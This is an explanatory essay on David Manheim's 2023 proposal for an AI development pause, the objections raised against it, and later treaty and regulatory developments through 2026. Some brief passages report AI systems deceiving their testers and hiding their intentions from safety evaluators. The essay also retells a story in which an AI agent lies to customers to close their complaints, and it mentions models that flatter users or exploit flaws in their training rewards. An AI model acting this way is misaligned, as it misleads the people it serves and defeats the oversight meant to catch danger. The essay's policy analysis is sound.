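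Manheim and Bensinger disagreed most about short pauses. If dangerous AI were three years away, a two-year pause followed by 18 months of faster development would delay it by six months but halve the time researchers had to work with improving models. Manheim said it would be reasonable to prefer, say, a 50% chance of controlling AI without the pause to a 10% chance with it. Bensinger thought humanity would almost certainly die in either case, so he preferred the extra six months, which governments might use to step in. Manheim replied that governments usually take years to react, and that a pause would delay the evidence needed to persuade them.

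Both views make sense given the two men's forecasts, and neither man changed his position. In his second essay, Manheim wrote that a naive pause of fixed length was more plausible than he had thought, but that he still disagreed with Bensinger about how bad it might be.

Bensinger's best criticism was of Manheim's statement that no existing proposal had the support it needed. Bensinger argued that good ideas may never gain support if people back a policy only after others have. Manheim called for the 2025 law even though no government had agreed to pass it, which suggests that he didn't follow his own rule very strictly.

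### Could the ban last too long?

Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, had the opposite worry, that a pause could last too long. He put the chance of an indefinite legal ban that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years at between 10% and 50%. Such a ban could start as a short pause, as in Germany, where a three-month moratorium on nuclear power announced after the 2011 Fukushima accident became part of a permanent phase-out. Barnett thought a pause on AI might continue by default because an AI system could hide its intentions, which would make it hard for developers to prove that it was safe. He doubted that they could do so within decades.

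This is a serious problem for a plan in which bans end when experts are satisfied. Manheim did not really dispute the premise. He told Monroe that the bar for proving safety was higher than anything anyone thought feasible, and told Barnett that he wanted continued restrictions, forever if necessary, on systems that were not "pretty rigorously provably safe". He compared this to banning nuclear tests while allowing laboratory work that leads to better power plants. Barnett said he would be fine with lasting rules against dangerous AI if anybody knew how to write them, but that "moratorium" normally means that nobody builds the technology. Manheim answered that the world needed a stop button in case safety research failed, and that it could not build one later.

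In his second essay, Manheim also replied that he did not believe a policy would stay in place indefinitely once people agreed that it was irrelevant. That is probably true, but people still dispute the value of the rules Barnett used as examples. American law permits new nuclear plants, yet the country's nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990, which Barnett blamed partly on regulators who kept adding restrictions. Human cloning is also an awkward precedent, because Manheim cited it to show that states can ban a promising technology, while Barnett cited it as a ban that may never end.

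Barnett also argued that any long ban would need ever more intrusive enforcement, because training keeps getting cheaper. He cited an estimate from computer vision that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every nine months. If the same rate applied to language models, which is only an assumption, developers could match GPT-4 after five years with about a hundredth of the compute. Regulators would have to keep lowering the compute limit, and the rules would cover more and more computers.

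In the comments under *What's in a Pause?*, Lukas Gloor proposed that, alongside his compute cap, manufacturers could build tamper-proof mechanisms into chips to report their location and past activity, or to let officials shut them down remotely. He thought widespread use was at least several years away, and he warned that limiting compute might not be enough if the main advances came from better algorithms.

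Manheim said Barnett had mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, longer than he had expected. A decade is also a more plausible lifetime for an inspection treaty than half a century, because inspectors can find a few large data centres much more easily than thousands of small ones.

### Which models, and when?

The commenter tommcgrath accused Manheim of mixing two kinds of harm. Manheim had called AI an emergency that was already hurting people, but some of his evidence came from specialised systems such as MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that can also suggest toxic molecules. A pause on frontier models, those at least as capable as the strongest existing ones, would not affect such systems. Manheim replied that governments needed to track compute in both cases.

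That reply is too brief to meet the objection, because tracking large training runs could easily miss a small specialised model. Manheim's essay included separate measures for specialised models and for existing crimes, and present harms are a good argument for those. His 2025 ban needs a different justification. Bensinger suggested one, which is that future systems may kill everyone and preparing a response may take years. Bensinger also noted that anyone can answer an argument from present harms by pointing to AI's present benefits.

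Others thought the ban would come too early to be useful. Belrose argued that researchers learn to align AI by testing their ideas on real systems, and that before GPT-3 they had produced mostly misleading theory. Manheim told her that several people had already questioned this. One of them, Rafael Harth, argued that training a chatbot to behave nicely may leave its underlying goals unchanged. Manheim later wrote that he had been very surprised to meet people who expected AI to be safe by default.

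On 25 September, three days after Manheim's second essay, an anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory argued for conditional pauses. Alexander explained that the appeal of waiting is that a pause helps safety research most just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have the most advanced models to study. But perhaps nobody will know when that point has come.

Manheim's law would require approval before training, while a conditional pause would let a developer continue until a test indicated danger. The conditional approach is better for research on models that turn out to be harmless. But it needs people who can run the tests and officials who can order a halt, and governments would have to create most of that capacity beforehand. Manheim's monitoring proposals would therefore be useful under either approach.

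### An agency like the FDA?

In his October summary, Alexander wrote that Manheim "suggests a monitoring agency like the FDA", the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. As Alexander described it, the agency would fast-track small models and minor new uses of existing ones, and test frontier models for dangerous abilities such as hacking or copying themselves. The pause would last only until the agency was running. Governments would take hostile steps, such as restricting chip exports, only against countries that refused to cooperate.

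Manheim's essay never mentions the FDA, a fast track or chip exports. The FDA comparison fits his three classes of risk fairly well, and it reflects that the 2025 ban would hold until a regulator existed. However, the FDA is a national agency, while Manheim's law called for an international reviewer. Someone who read only Alexander's summary could easily miss that the plan depended on many states giving a new body the power to reject models.

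The comparison also changes how the plan sounds to critics such as Belrose, who had already used the FDA as an example of an agency that slows research down. Alexander accepted that regulators tend to block good things along with bad ones, and he thought this might be worth accepting if AI could destroy the world. He was less sure that regulation would work, because a sufficiently capable AI might deliberately deceive the officials testing it or be dangerous even inside the test environment. Manheim's approval system would share this weakness, since his regulator could also approve a dangerous model by mistake.

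## What has Manheim argued since, and what became of his proposals?

After the debate Manheim mostly wrote about other things. The titles of his posts over the next two years, under the username Davidmanheim, range from mathematical alignment to protecting electrical grids from solar storms, and none is about a pause or a moratorium. When he returned to the subject in March 2026, he asked for a treaty against unsafe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He no longer included the size limit or the 2025 date.

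### The costs of standing still

In *Safe Stasis Fallacy* (February 2024), Manheim criticised the assumption that if a technology stands still, society will too. He took the idea and the example of nuclear power from the writer Lewis Anslow. Campaigners who delayed nuclear plants were not campaigning for coal, but the world burned more of it because demand for electricity kept growing. Manheim thought some people in EA made the same mistake about AI. If developers stopped at the models of early 2024, people would still use those models to spread disinformation and automate office work. Society would also lose productivity gains that might have paid for a universal basic income.

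Manheim had already conceded in 2023 that regulation could block great benefits, so his later position is less of a retreat than it may sound. He now called the choice "a risk-risk tradeoff" and left open whether accelerating, favouring protective technologies or shutting everything down was safest.

One reader worried that companies would use the argument as an excuse, much as oil companies point to future biofuels while they keep polluting. The argument does have this weakness, because nobody can disprove a benefit that is always a few years away. Another reader, who had worked on regulation in both the nuclear and AI industries, thought an effective pause was impossible and compared technical progress to the tide. Manheim answered that public pressure seemed to have stopped the tide in nuclear power. Public pressure did slow nuclear power a great deal, but by Manheim's own account this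 led to more use of coal.

### Biology and weapons

Manheim's 2023 case had relied on the danger that people would use AI to develop weapons. In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (May 2024), he warned against applying lessons from one field to the other. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and are better understood every year. AI could do harm through computer networks, markets, courts or elections, few of which were designed to survive an attack. Governments also have decades of practice tracking disease and handling pathogens safely. Manheim estimated that at most a few thousand people were working to manage the risks of AI, on perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars a year.

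A commenter named Steve objected that whether an analogy is good depends on the point it is used to make. Manheim accepted some narrow comparisons, for example that states might pursue AI as they pursued biological weapons, without appreciating what would happen if it escaped their control. But he strongly opposed telling the public that AI needs the same regulation as pathogens.

He also wrote that no international law banned the misuse of AI or the development of dangerous systems. This is too sweeping by his own 2023 reading of the Biological Weapons Convention, because that treaty applies no matter what tools a weapon's developer uses.

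Manheim has been cautious about how many people would attempt a mass-casualty attack. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he suggested that the first thing to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". If few people want to kill on a large scale, making the expertise easier to get will lead to fewer attacks than one would expect from the number of people who gain it. The past record offers limited reassurance, because almost nobody had the expertise then. Still, the rarity of terrorism makes weapons a weaker basis for restricting all large models, and Manheim's 2026 argument rests on superintelligence instead.

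### Speed

In May 2025 Manheim gave a more theoretical reason for caution in response to Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had criticised the AI safety community for favouring stability and control over open-ended change. Manheim argued that people cooperate when the rules stay the same long enough to learn them, and that very fast technological change removes this stability.

A standard repeated game shows how this works, though Manheim did not give the calculation. Suppose two states earn 3 points each in a round where both keep an agreement and 1 point each where both cheat. A state that cheats alone earns 5. Each state keeps the agreement until the other cheats, and after that it always cheats. Let $p$ be the probability that the same game continues for another round, and suppose that nothing carries over if the game changes. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating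 if

$$\frac{3}{1-p} \geq 5 + \frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is true when $p$ is at least one half. If both states think there is a 60% chance that new technology will change the game before the next round, each does better by cheating now. An AI treaty would therefore be easier to keep while AI was changing slowly, which is a reason to negotiate early.

Manheim still thought that societies should build housing, energy and transport quickly, but he wanted caution, even extreme caution, in a few fields. He wrote that whether to build smarter-than-human AI should be an active collective choice, and that the least cautious people should not be able to make that choice for everyone else. All of this fits his 2023 position.

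Other parts of the essay fit less well. In 2023 he had borrowed Nick Bostrom's idea of a "black ball" technology. He now rejected Bostrom's picture of someone drawing technologies from an urn, because many people develop technologies at once and most inventions barely change the course of society. He also wrote that society did not need "better governance choke points", and called for better norms, defaults and cultural narratives. An international regulator that can refuse any large model is about as clear a choke point as anyone could design, and Manheim did not explain how else a society would enforce its collective choice. (He was doubtful about oversight in general that year. In July, on LessWrong, Davidmanheim linked to a paper under the title *No, We're Not Getting Meaningful Oversight of AI*.)

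In October 2025 Manheim took up the speed of AI development again, this time in fiction, with *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*. Some people blame Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose warnings helped start the field of AI safety, for inspiring the companies that sped AI up. Manheim imagined a world in which nobody had worried about AI and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist. Investment begins later, and language models spread as dull office software. A telecom company's AI agent learns to close complaints by telling customers that an engineer has already visited. Software vendors sell more dashboards, and nobody calls for a pause. By 2027 large companies have discovered that bigger models are profitable, and they have much better chips to train them on. Progress speeds up sharply, and the companies deploy superhuman, misaligned systems without noticing the danger.

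This is close to the overhang that Nora Belrose warned about in 2023, except that the delay comes from lack of interest rather than a ban. In the story the slow years do no good, because nobody uses them to work on safety or build institutions. That supports Manheim's earlier view that a short pause achieves little by itself. But he admitted that a story is not evidence, and this one depends on some convenient details. For example, ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the most advanced chip-making machines, licenses its technology to several other firms in the story. If it had kept the monopoly, a chip shortage would probably have made the later acceleration much slower.

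### The book and the superintelligence statement

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by the co-founders of the company Mechanize, argued that the book offered no meaningful empirical evidence and that the most plausible risks were those with precedents in existing systems, such as models that flatter users or exploit flaws in their training rewards. One of the co-founders, Matthew Barnett, had argued with Manheim in 2023 about bans that last too long.

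Manheim objected in the comments that the critics were accepting only one kind of evidence. Another commenter developed the point, arguing that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so its absence from weaker ones proves little. The reasoning is valid, but it doesn't show how likely the behaviour is, and regulators would need some idea of that to decide which models to refuse. Manheim was defending a type of argument in this exchange and did not say whether he agreed with the book's claim that disaster is nearly certain.

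The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 71,000 people have signed it. The first condition closely resembles Manheim's 2023 plan to relax bans as experts came to agree that systems were safe, and the second resembles his 2025 call for a collective choice. It is unclear whether he signed the statement, and no comment by him on it has been found.

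### The 2026 treaty argument

Manheim's most direct statement since the debate is *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* (March 2026). In it, he answered people who thought it was too early to discuss a treaty because nobody knew what the rules would be. He argued that countries with a clear, shared goal can work out the rules during negotiations and revise them after signing.

He first described a failure he had watched closely, the pandemic treaty that governments proposed in 2021 without agreeing on what it should achieve. Some wanted fairer access to vaccines, others stronger supply chains or more attention to animal health. By Manheim's account, the result contains a little of everything and no real commitments. His example of success was nuclear arms control. In 1946 the US and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to control nuclear weapons, but most people wanted to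 avoid a nuclear war, and states negotiated a series of partial treaties over the following decades.

The ozone treaties support Manheim's case. In 1985 governments signed a framework convention that set no limits on CFCs, and they agreed on limits two years later. Climate change is less encouraging, because nearly every state accepted the goal in 1992 and emissions kept rising. Manheim overstates the nuclear record when he says that nuclear powers have generally embraced a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The US and Russia, which own most of these weapons, have no such policy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, 22 years after the failed 1946 plan, and Manheim acknowledged that the world was lucky nuclear weapons spread slowly in that period.

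Much therefore depends on whether governments really share the goal, which Manheim stated as "no-one builds ASI [artificial superintelligence] until we are sure it is safe". Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argued similarly that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Hardly any government would disagree, but a government that thinks its own system will be safe can agree and still build that system. Manheim's 2023 claim that nearly everyone opposed building dangerous systems is open to the same objection.

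One reader pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already written an example treaty. Its researchers published one version in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Manheim replied that such drafts count, but "they won't go anywhere" and so would not determine what a real treaty contained. Another reader agreed with him and compared the process to trade talks, in which neither side knows the other's limits at the start. On this view, it is premature to say that China or the US would never agree, because either might accept an unwelcome rule in exchange for something else. That is a better answer to Gerald Monroe's 2023 scepticism than Manheim gave at the time, although it assumes both governments want to negotiate.

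Manheim has kept the central idea of his 2023 case, an international ban with no fixed end and rules that can change. He has made its target more specific, and now says that companies must be told their race to superintelligence is over. He wants companies that find a way around the rules to be told to stop, and the rules to be updated. This fits his years of research on how people game measures, but it would mean halting companies that had broken no existing rule.

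He has also separated superintelligence from present harms. In 2023 he presented measures against fraud, discrimination and election interference as part of the same plan. In 2026 he still wanted such rules, but not if they further delayed action on the catastrophic risks. He has become less definite about existing models, too. In 2023 he promised that a moratorium would leave them in place, but he now lists a ban on existing frontier systems among the questions for negotiators.

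Manheim's sense of urgency has not changed much. In 2023 he wrote that "We absolutely cannot delay responding", a line Rob Bensinger endorsed in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*. In 2026 Manheim wrote that work on a framework treaty should have begun at least a few years earlier, and that he hoped it was not too late.

### What governments did

Governments came closer to meeting Manheim's 2023 request for registration of large AI models than any of his other requests. In May 2024 he wrote that nobody had yet settled what AI companies should report, and that no body existed to receive the reports. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training passes $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Manheim had wanted registration for anything larger than GPT-3, which took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations to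 train, so the EU's threshold is roughly 30 times higher. Developers of smaller general-purpose models must still keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data.

He also wanted an international reviewer that could reject a model, but none exists. The European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but companies do not need its approval before training or release. In the US, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare,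 2026) treated the outcome as licensing in practice.

The episode supports Manheim's 2023 claim that governments already had legal powers they could use on AI. But one government acted alone, under a law written for exports.

No country adopted Manheim's proposed ban on unreviewed models larger than GPT-4. Epoch AI (2025) counted more than 30 models trained with over $10^{25}$ operations by June 2025 in *Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4*, and developers have released many more since. That threshold is about half of GPT-4's estimated compute, so a few of the 30 may be smaller than GPT-4. Without an international reviewer to approve them, the ban would have blocked all the models larger than GPT-4.

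It would probably have missed some capable models too. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail to estimate its size. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, or piece of text, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is

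$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}.$$

That is about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, yet DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of GPT-4o, OpenAI's newer and stronger model. If regulators had measured size by training compute, V3 would have been legal without review. Lukas Gloor pointed out this weakness in fixed limits in 2023, and it appeared before the ban would have started.

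Talks between the US and China have gone further than many of Manheim's critics expected, but have not yet produced a treaty. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. He gave no details. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Manheim's 2026 essay implies that the missing details are no reason for despair, because negotiators can add them later. The bigger problem is that "human control" is a much looser goal than Manheim's, and a government could accept it while racing to build superintelligence.
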